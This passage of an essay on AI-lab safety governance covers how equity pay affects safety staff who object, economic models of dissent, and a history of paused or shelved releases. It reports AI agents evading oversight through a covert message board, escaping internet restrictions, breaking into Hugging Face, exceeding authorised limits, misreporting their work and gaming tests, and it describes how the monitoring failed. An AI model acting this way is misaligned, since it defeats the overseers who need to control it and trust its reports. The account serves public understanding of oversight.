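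Within a week of the first article, OpenAI promised former staff in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, NBC Los Angeles reported. OpenAI also said it would stop enforcing the non-disparagement terms and remove them from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo's refusal may therefore have cost him little, though he could not have known that when he refused. Whistleblowers later complained to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's employee agreements.

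These promises are still the public basis of OpenAI's terms. An employee who leaves keeps her vested equity without signing a release and can criticise the company, but she must keep its secrets. OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people are the most likely to negotiate such agreements, so a departing head of safety may have less freedom to speak than a junior researcher.

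OpenAI was less definite about share sales. It said in 2024 that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change, but this was not a promise never to exclude a critic. The company has since reorganised and has not published the share agreements its staff now sign, so outsiders cannot check whether it has removed the old discretionary powers.

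Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In October 2024, it promised in its scaling policy not to use such terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

### Earlier vesting

At most start-ups, employees must work for a year before their first shares vest (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). OpenAI cut this period to six months in April 2025 and abolished it in December. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff that the change would encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI wanted to ease the fear of being dismissed before receiving any shares, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). Simo was presumably thinking of ambitious projects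 rather than safety objections, but the change also gives a new safety researcher less reason to fear that objecting will mean leaving without shares.

Anthropic still had a six-month minimum for vesting in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the dangers of AI after four months there. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would vest. Under OpenAI's newer rule, he would have kept about four months' worth. But that equity would have given him a financial interest in Anthropic, and he cited his lack of one as a reason to believe him. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

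The protection is real but brief. Take a grant of $4.8 million that vests at $100,000 a month over four years, and suppose the share price never moves. What a dismissed employee keeps depends on the minimum period only if the dismissal comes early:

| Dismissed after | Keeps with a 12-month minimum | Keeps with a six-month minimum | Keeps with no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | nothing | nothing | $300,000 |
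| 8 months | nothing | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| 18 months | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |

After eighteen months, she loses the other $3 million under all three rules. A head of safety has usually been at the company for more than a year, so abolishing the minimum does not help her.

A safety employee may have more to lose as time passes. Technology companies commonly give staff further equity grants each year, and each grant vests over four years. Suppose the employee in the table receives another $2.4 million at the end of each year. After three years she has $1.2 million left to vest from her first grant and $5.4 million from the later ones. Her unvested total is then $6.6 million, compared with $4.8 million on the day she arrived.

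A rising share price has the same effect. Anthropic bought or arranged the sale of shares in April 2026 at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). An employee whose unvested shares were worth $1 million at that price had $3.2 million at stake when the company listed seven months later.

With annual grants, an employee can also lose a lot of money through retaliation subtler than firing. If the executive in charge of the hospital launch can cut the head of safety's next grant from $2.4 million to $1 million, objecting could cost her $1.4 million that she was never entitled to, even if she keeps her job.

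### Selling shares before and after a listing

An employee can own valuable vested shares and still be short of cash. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher, with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company had listed and a further waiting period had passed. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that the shares were a huge part of his net worth and that he feared the price could halve. Ho left to start a business, but a researcher who left in protest over safety could also hold shares they could not sell, while having a mortgage to pay and no salary.

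Until a company goes public, it largely decides when its staff can sell their shares. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, Anthropic's 2025 buyback let current and former employees with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each. An employee who sold $2 million of shares could afford to be dismissed, but a colleague who had joined eighteen months before the buyback could not take part.

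A listing should eventually reduce this dependence, because anyone with unrestricted shares can sell them on the stock exchange. But insiders usually agree not to sell for a fixed period, known as a lock-up. Under Anthropic's staggered lock-up, staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Former employees' shares also become eligible for sale in stages, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which cites the prospectus, so the head of safety would not automatically lose these opportunities by leaving.

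After those two windows, most Anthropic employees will have to schedule their sales in advance, stating the number of shares, the price and the date. Many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading, and it protects a safety officer from the suspicion that she sold because of a bad test result. But an employee who learns of a dangerous flaw cannot quickly sell shares before she objects.

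The dates can also put her at odds with her colleagues. If the hospital launch falls two weeks before the annual results, a six-week delay might lower the share price just as thousands of them are allowed to sell. OpenAI has been preparing for its own stock market listing, and its safety staff may face the same conflict over timing.

### Losing money without losing any shares

If the company dismisses its head of safety for refusing to approve a release, she loses her unvested shares, and a clawback can take her vested ones too. Even if the company never punishes her, the refusal can cost her money, because her shares lose value if it delays the release and investors mark the company down. Her colleagues would lose money too, including the people who will write her performance review.

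A safety employee who owns shares can lose a large sum if an objection lowers the share price. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. For an employee with 100,000 shares, a 5% fall from that price is a loss of about $486,000, more than two years' pay at a salary of $200,000. It is much harder to estimate how far a six-week delay would move the price. The shares had opened that morning at $111.50, so they fell by about 13% within a day, although no safety officer had refused anything. An accident in a hospital could lower the price far more than a delay would, which gives employees with shares they can't yet sell a financial reason to be careful.

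Employees who plan to give the money away still have a conflict of interest. Anthropic offers to match shares that staff pledge to charity. For employees hired before 17 May 2024, it adds three shares for every one pledged, up to half of their vested holding. A researcher who wants none of the money for herself may still think about how a higher share price could help the causes she supports.

Even if a contract protected the head of safety against dismissal and forbade any clawback, she would still lose money if her objection lowered the value of her shares. She could avoid this only by owning fewer shares in the company whose models she judges.

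## What does economic theory say about pay and dissent?

The head of safety's shares give her a reason to approve the hospital model, but money can affect her work long before launch week. It can change how hard she looks for problems, what she reports and which plans her colleagues bring to her. Economists have built simple mathematical models of these effects, designed mostly for ordinary firms, banks or schools. They have tested some of the predictions on company data.

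### Investigating when the boss can overrule

Late tests on the hospital model take effort, and the head of safety has less reason to run them if she expects the chief executive to ignore the results. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. If the boss has formal authority, the subordinate's work affects the decision only when the boss has learned nothing, because otherwise he picks the project he prefers.

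Suppose the decision a safety employee wants is worth b to her, and the chief executive has a chance p of finding the answer himself. If he can overrule her, her gain from finding the answer is (1 − p)·b. If she has the final decision, she follows his advice only when she has learned nothing, and his choice is worth a fraction β of b to her. Her gain from finding the answer is then (1 − βp)·b. For illustration, if p is 80% and β is a half, her gain is 20% of b when he can overrule her and 60% when he can't. A veto could therefore make her test more thoroughly even if she never used it. The chief executive would lose some control, since she might sometimes block a release that he had good reason to want.

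A veto can also make a subordinate more open with her boss. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who has early information that would help the boss with his own inquiries. If her aims differ enough from his, she keeps it to herself, because a better-informed boss is more likely to overrule her. A subordinate who has the final decision can't be overruled, so she doesn't have this reason to withhold information.

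When time is short, the person who makes the proposal gains influence. In the economic model, the boss checks a product less carefully when it will soon be obsolete, because each week of checking takes up a larger share of its useful life. AI models become outdated quickly, and before a launch the proposal usually comes from the product team rather than from the head of safety.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top and a subordinate's right to decide is at most an informal promise. The chief executive will keep that promise if he would lose more in future by breaking it than he would gain now. On this view, a safety officer's veto is least reliable before the most valuable launches. The argument applies well to vetoes in policies that a company can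 rewrite, but less well to promises made to outside authorities, such as OpenAI's to the two attorneys general.

### Reports that move towards the boss's opinion

A chief executive usually can't tell whether the head of safety based a risk estimate on careful testing or a guess, but he can compare it with his own impression. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how pay based on such subjective judgements can distort what a subordinate reports. If both of them know something about the truth, a subordinate who investigates properly will tend to agree with her boss, so rewarding agreement encourages her to work. But if she has some idea of what he thinks, she can also earn the reward by moving her report towards his opinion.

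Suppose her tests suggest a 10% chance that the hospital model will cause serious harm, and she knows the chief executive puts it at 2%. She might report 5%. He then treats her figure as independent support for a low estimate, although it partly reflects his own view. Nobody has threatened her, and she may not want the launch to go ahead. Prendergast concludes that a company may do better without performance pay for such a worker, accepting less effort in exchange for honest reports.

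Ewerhart and Schmitz argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the company doesn't have to choose, because what they call an integrity contract can make the worker both investigate and report truthfully. If they are right, the problem is how the contract is designed, not evaluation itself. Still, a bonus based on an executive's general impression of the head of safety is much closer to Prendergast's case than to a carefully designed contract.

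An adviser may also slant her advice even when she and her boss want nearly the same thing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who knows the merits of several projects and a boss who might reject them all. She tends to recommend a project that will look good to him, even if both would be better off with another. The head of safety might propose a two-week patch, although she thinks the six-week fix is better, because she fears her boss would reject the longer delay and launch with no fix.

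### Paying for what the company can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores in basic skills. Teachers paid this way may spend less time teaching creative thinking, which standard tests measure poorly. A bonus affects which tasks people focus on as well as how hard they work, so a stronger reward for one task can draw time away from the others.

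Everyone can see whether the head of safety met the launch date, but the quality of her judgement is much harder to observe. If she holds back the hospital model and no accident follows, nobody can be sure that releasing it would have led to one.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus for a measured task depends on the value of that task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an employee's extra hour of launch preparation is worth $500 to the company but takes 45 minutes from safety testing worth $800 an hour. The company gains $500 and loses $600, so it should not pay her a bonus for launch work. When the unmeasured task is essential, they find that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even for someone who doesn't mind an uncertain income. The result assumes people will do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for safety researchers,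 many of whom care about safety.

Shares work much like a bonus for the measured task, because investors can react to a successful launch the same day but have no accident to react to when a safety officer prevents one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom then show that a company dividing tasks between two employees does best to give one the tasks that are hard to measure and the other the tasks that are easy to measure, and to offer strong bonuses only to the second. An AI company following this advice would pay launch staff for launches, pay its testers a fixed salary, and not ask anyone to do both jobs. But they assume that a company can separate tasks freely. Researchers may spot problems in a model because they helped train it, so a company that separates training from testing could lose some of their knowledge.

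### How a reviewer changes what colleagues propose

A reviewer who seldom refuses proposals may still be effective, because her colleagues stop bringing her bad ones. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, model this with a trader and a risk manager. The trader sees a signal about which of two assets will pay off and proposes one. She is biased towards the riskier asset because she shares in its large gains but not in its losses. After she has chosen, the risk manager learns the cost of the capital the purchase would tie up, and approves it if his expected reward exceeds that cost.

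Suppose the signal favours the safer asset and is right 70% of the time. The risk manager earns the same from either asset if it succeeds, and in this invented example he approves the safer one 70% of the time and the riskier one 30%. The trader earns a bonus only if he approves her choice and it succeeds. The chance of both is 49% for the safer asset (0.7 × 0.7) and 9% for the riskier one (0.3 × 0.3), so she will propose the safer asset unless the riskier one pays her more than about 5.4 times as much.

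If the bank doubles the risk manager's reward when the riskier asset succeeds, he approves it 60% of the time. The trader's chance of a bonus from it rises to 18%, and she will propose it if it pays her more than about 2.7 times as much. The bank has weakened its risk control by giving the risk manager a larger share of the gains. It could also have weakened it without changing his pay, by offering the trader a bonus so large that even a 9% chance was worth taking. Large launch bonuses could similarly undermine a head of safety whose own salary is fixed.

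A trader who stands to gain a lot can also share some of that gain with the risk manager, for instance by helping him into a lucrative trading career. Landier and colleagues cite the French bank Société Générale's internal inquiry into its rogue-trading loss of January 2008, which described collusion by a middle-office employee assigned to the trader. At an AI company, an executive could offer the head of safety a bigger job after the launch without mentioning her approval.

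The people who carry out a decision can restrain it too. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) models an informed manager who chooses a project and an uninformed colleague who has to make it work. If the colleague would have preferred a different project, he won't put in much effort unless he has some assurance that she chose on the evidence. This gives her a reason to follow the evidence and makes her choices more credible, but he is also less enthusiastic about projects he dislikes. The published version finds that the benefits of disagreement can outweigh this drawback when information is useful and uncertainty is high, which is often true of a new AI model. A chief executive who staffed a launch entirely with enthusiasts would lose this check, even if the head of safety kept her veto.

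### Pay that buys silence

A company can also give an employee a stake in keeping a problem hidden. *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2004) studies a chief executive who exaggerates profits because he can sell some of his shares before the truth comes out. A division manager whose unit has done badly may be able to prove that the reported total is too high. She can threaten to expose him, so he gives her part of his gain to keep her quiet.

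The payment harms the company as well as the deceived investors. The division manager earns something when her unit fails, so she has less reason to make it succeed. In Friebel and Guriev's numerical example, each manager's effort falls from 0.5 to 0.31. The company's true value falls from 0.5 to 0.08, while investors who believe the accounts value it at 1.29.

The chief executive can give managers shares that they can sell early, before anyone threatens to expose him. Friebel and Guriev call these managers "accomplices" because they too would lose money if the truth came out. Promotion can have a similar effect. He may also tolerate a manager's own misconduct, since someone who has been stealing can't safely accuse him. Friebel and Guriev mention Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, who warned its chairman in a memo before the company collapsed and asked whether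 those "who didn't get rich over the last few years" could afford to stay.

This theory fits false accounts better than it fits a disputed release. The company has less reason to buy the head of safety's silence, because she may have only a judgement that other experts reject, while the division manager has proof that outsiders would recognise. AI companies also give shares to nearly all their staff to recruit and keep them, so the grants are not evidence of a plan to silence anyone, though they can discourage objections whatever the company intended.

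### The price of one objection

A rough formula can show what a safety officer has to weigh before she objects. Suppose she compares only the expected benefits and costs to herself, including what she would personally give up to prevent harm to others. She objects if:

s·h·B > d·(U + J) + s·δ·E

The left side is the expected value to her of preventing the harm. The right side has her expected loss from being dismissed and her expected loss on shares she already owns. All the values below are invented.

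| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chance that her objection succeeds | 0.5 |
| h | Chance that the release is harmful | Varies |
| B | Value to her of averting the harm, in money | Varies |
| d | Chance that the company dismisses her for objecting | 0.1 |
| U | Her unvested equity | $3 million |
| J | Her other losses if she loses the job | $0.5 million |
| E | Her vested equity | $4 million |
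| δ | Fall in the value of her vested equity if the release is delayed | 0.02 |

Her expected loss from dismissal is 10% of $3.5 million, or $350,000. A delay would cost her 2% of $4 million, or $80,000, but her objection has only a 50% chance of causing one, so the expected cost is $40,000. Objecting therefore costs her $390,000 on average. Because it works only half the time, h·B must exceed twice that, or $780,000. If she puts the chance of harm at 10%, she will object only if preventing it is worth more than $7.8 million to her, which is more than the $7 million that all her shares are worth.

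The table shows how two protections change this result.

| Protection | Expected cost of objecting | h·B must exceed | B must exceed, if h is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.39 million | $0.78 million | $7.8 million |
| She keeps her unvested equity if dismissed | $0.09 million | $0.18 million | $1.8 million |
| A binding veto, so that s = 1 | $0.43 million | $0.43 million | $4.3 million |
| Both | $0.13 million | $0.13 million | $1.3 million |

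The veto slightly raises the expected cost of objecting, because the delay becomes certain. She is still more likely to object, since she no longer risks her job for a refusal that may achieve nothing. Dividing the original inequality by s makes this clearer:

h·B > d·(U + J)/s + δ·E

The risk of dismissal deters an objection more when the objection is unlikely to work. If the officer could only advise and had a 5% chance of persuading the chief executive, h·B would have to exceed about $7.1 million for objecting to be worthwhile. Many advisers in that position would stay silent even if they thought the release was dangerous.

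In the table, letting her keep her unvested equity does more than giving her a veto, because she already has a fair chance of success. With the other numbers unchanged, the veto would do more if her chance of success without it were below about 14%.

A veto may also make dismissal more likely, since an executive who can't overrule an officer has a stronger reason to replace her. If the veto raised her risk of dismissal from 10% to 20%, h·B would again have to exceed $780,000, so she would be no more willing to object than before.

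### What the formula leaves out

Protecting officers who object can lead to needless objections. Suppose averting the harm is worth $10 million to the officer. Without protection, she objects when the chance of harm is above 7.8%. With both protections, she objects when it is above 1.3%, so she might delay a release that is almost 99% likely to be harmless. That could be sensible if the possible harm were a failure across many hospitals, but the formula leaves out what customers and the company lose from a delay. Bigus and Momsen (2023) warn in a survey of whistleblowing research that protection from retaliation can encourage meritless complaints. *Whistleblowing*, an article in the American Political Science Review, finds that such protection can also affect managers' ability to get employees to work hard.

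The formula covers a single objection, but a head of safety may review a dozen releases a year. The chief executive may listen more readily after she objects and proves right, but he may stop listening if she objects too often. She therefore has a reason to let small risks pass and keep her influence for large ones. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss may also gain from a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, because they then work harder on everything else. This would help a safety officer with routine decisions but not with the hospital launch.

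Her reputation outside the company could change the result in either direction. Another employer may admire her for objecting, as Anthropic presumably admired Leike when it hired him, or may think she is difficult. Staying silent is also risky, because her name will be on the approval if the hospital model causes an accident.

Some officers care about the company's success for its own sake. A researcher may have joined because she believes the world is safer if this company stays ahead of its rivals, and a six-week delay would then trouble her even if she owned no shares. Suppose she would pay $500,000 to avoid that setback. Even with both protections, h·B would have to exceed $630,000 instead of $130,000, and no job guarantee would remove the difference. She may care just as sincerely about patients, and protecting her income need not weaken that concern. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler,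 Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment on reporting law-breaking that financial rewards increased reporting without much reducing people's other motives.

The head of safety's estimate of the danger may depend on what she and her colleagues stand to lose. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who prefer to believe in a good future and can ignore bad news about it. This denial spreads when it harms others, because colleagues' mistakes make the truth more painful to face. If optimistic colleagues persuaded the head of safety that the chance of harm was 2% rather than 10%, she would object without protection only if preventing it were worth $39 million to her, rather than $7.8 million. Otherwise she would sign in good faith, without any pressure.

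### The case for paying safety staff in shares

Shares can also make an employee more careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that people who own an asset have reason to protect its long-run value, and may even use it too cautiously. In Friebel and Guriev's model, a chief executive reports profits honestly if his shares pay out only after the truth is known. Aghion and Tirole add that pay tied to profits can increase a subordinate's real authority, because the boss has less reason to check someone whose interests are closer to his own. A chief executive might therefore take the head of safety more seriously if he knew a delay would cost her money too.

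The formula can include this effect. Let λ be the fraction of her vested equity that she would lose if the company released a harmful model. Averting the release saves her h·λ·E on average, while delaying it costs her δ·E. Her vested shares therefore give her a financial reason to object when h·λ is greater than δ, however many she owns. If the chance of harm is 10% and an accident would halve the share price, h·λ is 5%, which is more than the 2% cost of delay. If an accident would lower the price by 10%, h·λ is 1%, and her shares give her a reason to stay silent.

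This works only if she still owns the shares when the harm becomes known. Unvested shares give her a stake in the later price, but she loses them if the company dismisses her. If the harm has a 10% chance of occurring and would halve the share price, averting it would save her an average of $150,000 on her $3 million of unvested equity. But the risk of losing that equity adds $600,000 to the amount that h·B must exceed. Shares that she could not sell for several years, but would keep after dismissal, would avoid this conflict. They would still give her no financial reason to prevent harm that never affected the share price, such as an attack on a hospital that nobody traced back to the model.

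## When have safety objections stopped a release, and when were they overridden?

The formula for a single objection depends heavily on s, the chance that the objection succeeds. Nobody can calculate s from the public record, because only a handful of disputes are known and most come from OpenAI. But the known cases show how objections failed and what had usually gone wrong before a company agreed to stop.

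### Going around the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's earliest known disputes of this kind concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that was supposed to review new models for serious risks before their release. In 2022, without the board's approval, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo described the episode in Kevin Roose's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, published by the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that it had used an early GPT-4 without the board's prior review.

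Microsoft hadn't asked the safety board, so it had no objection to overrule. Kokotajlo also said that the board, once it knew, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely, but that claim rests on his word.

*The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Altman, describes two other episodes. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. The following year, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who oversaw the lawyers, and he did not know where Altman had got that impression. Complaints like these contributed to the directors' decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though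 he was back within days.

Hagey's account draws on people who wanted Altman removed, and an honest misunderstanding about an approval could look much like a false claim. Either way, the error was discovered only because a director or a senior executive asked for proof. A head of safety several levels below the chief executive might have taken his word.

### Testing to a fixed date

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety testers had about a week for tests under the company's new Preparedness Framework, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One member of the preparedness team said the team had completed the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

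The Wall Street Journal later reported that an analysis after the launch had found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. In its published assessment, OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion, a level at which its framework allowed release. Even if the Journal was right, this is hard to call an override, because nobody is known to have refused to approve the launch. The testers objected to the schedule but kept to it. If they had needed a second week to find a problem, they would have had nothing definite to object to on launch day.

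OpenAI has admitted more about an April 2025 update to the same model. Some expert testers felt that the new version behaved slightly oddly, but automated tests and user trials had gone well, and the company released it. The model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The following month, it wrote that launching had been the wrong decision. The testers were right to be uneasy, but their concern was vague and they had not identified flattery as the fault. A company that delayed every launch over such an impression would release very little.

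### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The clearest reported case of executives rejecting a specific safety warning comes from 2026. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

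The Times saw the messages, so the evidence is better than recollection alone, but the employees are unnamed and their jobs unknown. An OpenAI spokesman responded that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, which doesn't contradict the emails. Other employees told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved, but this doesn't establish who answered the two employees. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later letter in which Congressman Greg Casar and other House Democrats said that OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees' warnings when it replied to his questions on 31 August.

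The employees' concern was well founded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on the tests that led to the breach. The monitoring system OpenAI had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This suggests that better monitoring could have prevented the breach, but it does not prove that heeding the emails would have. OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight by August, and a system built in the spring could have missed the same signs.

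OpenAI also failed to act on what its own staff had seen. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared service for installing software, and the agents came to use the service as a message board. On 26 May, one of them used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May. The agents later gained administrator access to the service, and by 4 July they had overloaded it until it stopped working.

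The next day, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team closed one route of attack, removed exposed passwords and later rebuilt the service, unintentionally erasing the message board. The company then resumed the tests. Within days the agents had built a new message board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. The leaders handling the July incident neither knew about the message board nor understood what the agents' communication meant, so they restarted the tests without knowing the strongest reason to wait.

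Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote OpenAI's admission in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The volume of testing may explain part of the failure. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. A team that sees something strange in May needs to know who can stop the tests, and OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on this and on who can approve a restart.

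### Four stops at OpenAI

After the breach, OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its models several times within about ten weeks. No published account describes a safety staff member refusing approval while executives wanted to continue.

| Decision | What came first | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face breach and early test results for Astra | Most of this training resumed after two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
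| Slower development and release of GPT-6 Astra | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber ability | OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, with limits on its cyber abilities |
| Pause in training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | An agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October, except for the model involved |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's October release | Internal tests of its honesty and obedience to limits | OpenAI shelved the release without a new date |

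The first pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful actions. By the time OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, the public had known for four weeks that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also broken into four other services. OpenAI has since presented the pause as an example of keeping its commitment to slow or stop development when the risk is unacceptable. The pause did have real drawbacks for the company, including delays to its research. But OpenAI paused after the harm, when executives had their own strong reason to agree with the safety staff.

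### Astra and the rule for Critical models

GPT-6 Astra is the closest real case to the hospital model. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability, which includes finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

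A written rule seems to have made a difference in this case. Once the tests pointed to a Critical rating, anyone who wanted to continue as before would have had to break or rewrite a published policy, or argue that the results meant less than they appeared to. Astra hadn't been involved in the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI wasn't simply fixing the model responsible for it. But the breach was less than a month old, and it is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have applied its rule as strictly without a recent incident.

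OpenAI began releasing Astra only 27 days after the announcement. The original release date was never public, so the true delay may have been longer or shorter. Meanwhile, the safety concern led the company to train Astra to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks, add monitoring and restrict its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A head of safety who asked for six weeks might similarly be offered three weeks and a restricted version, which could be a good outcome if the restrictions worked.

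Evidence on whether OpenAI had done enough is mixed. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one test, the company gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with decoy systems nearby that they could attack to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked the decoys 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results may be right. A safety officer who wanted to delay the release could therefore cite the institute's finding, even if an executive cited OpenAI's test in favour of launching.

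### A power to halt that worked slowly

In August, OpenAI gave some of its staff something close to their own power to pause activity. The company pages its safety, security and research teams for the most serious monitoring alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This goes further than a right to advise, because the teams do not first have to persuade anyone that the model is dangerous.

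The arrangement had an early test on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to have no live internet access used the system that looks up web addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reports. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If the alert had the highest priority, that was about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

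The halted training run is the best evidence that staff below the top of OpenAI can stop something without first persuading the chief executive, although the people who halted it are unnamed. They hesitated even though they had a live alert and a recent disaster in mind, and were stopping one training run rather than a launch with a public date. The power to halt work is much less useful if staff aren't sure when they should use it.

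OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. Ending that training permanently was a bigger sacrifice than a short delay, and OpenAI did it over an incident that seems to have done little harm.

OpenAI also decided itself when to end the pause. It had teams of agents try to break out of its closed computing environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. The company made repairs and resumed training 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had found more weaknesses, including one that agents could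 have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. Six days later, Casar and 19 other House Democrats were still asking Altman to keep the pause in place until there was independent oversight.

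### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public example of a model being shelved after safety staff found a problem before release. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026. Its safety team found that the model sometimes continued with tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

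Jain described a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but along with this persistence it seems to have become more willing to exceed its instructions. The company gave up this commercial improvement, at least for a time, and announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome.

The public accounts agree that researchers raised the problems. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the company abandoned the launch after they did so. These accounts all draw on OpenAI's statements and one Wall Street Journal report, and none identifies who made the final decision. Under the framework, that would normally be the chief executive or his delegate. It is unclear whether Jain had to fight for the result or Altman agreed at once.

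He had several reasons to agree. OpenAI had announced three days earlier that it was pausing its most capable models, and Altman had spent part of the month calling for slower AI development. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than four weeks, so customers already had a strong new model. The faults would also have annoyed those customers, because businesses don't want software that goes beyond its instructions and then misreports what it did. But executives who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra might still launch the hospital model on Thursday, because it might do everything its buyers ask, and most of the harm would fall on patients rather than buyers.

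### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's stops followed a similar sequence. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later postponed the first stage of training for its next model by more than six weeks, as Mynavi News reported.

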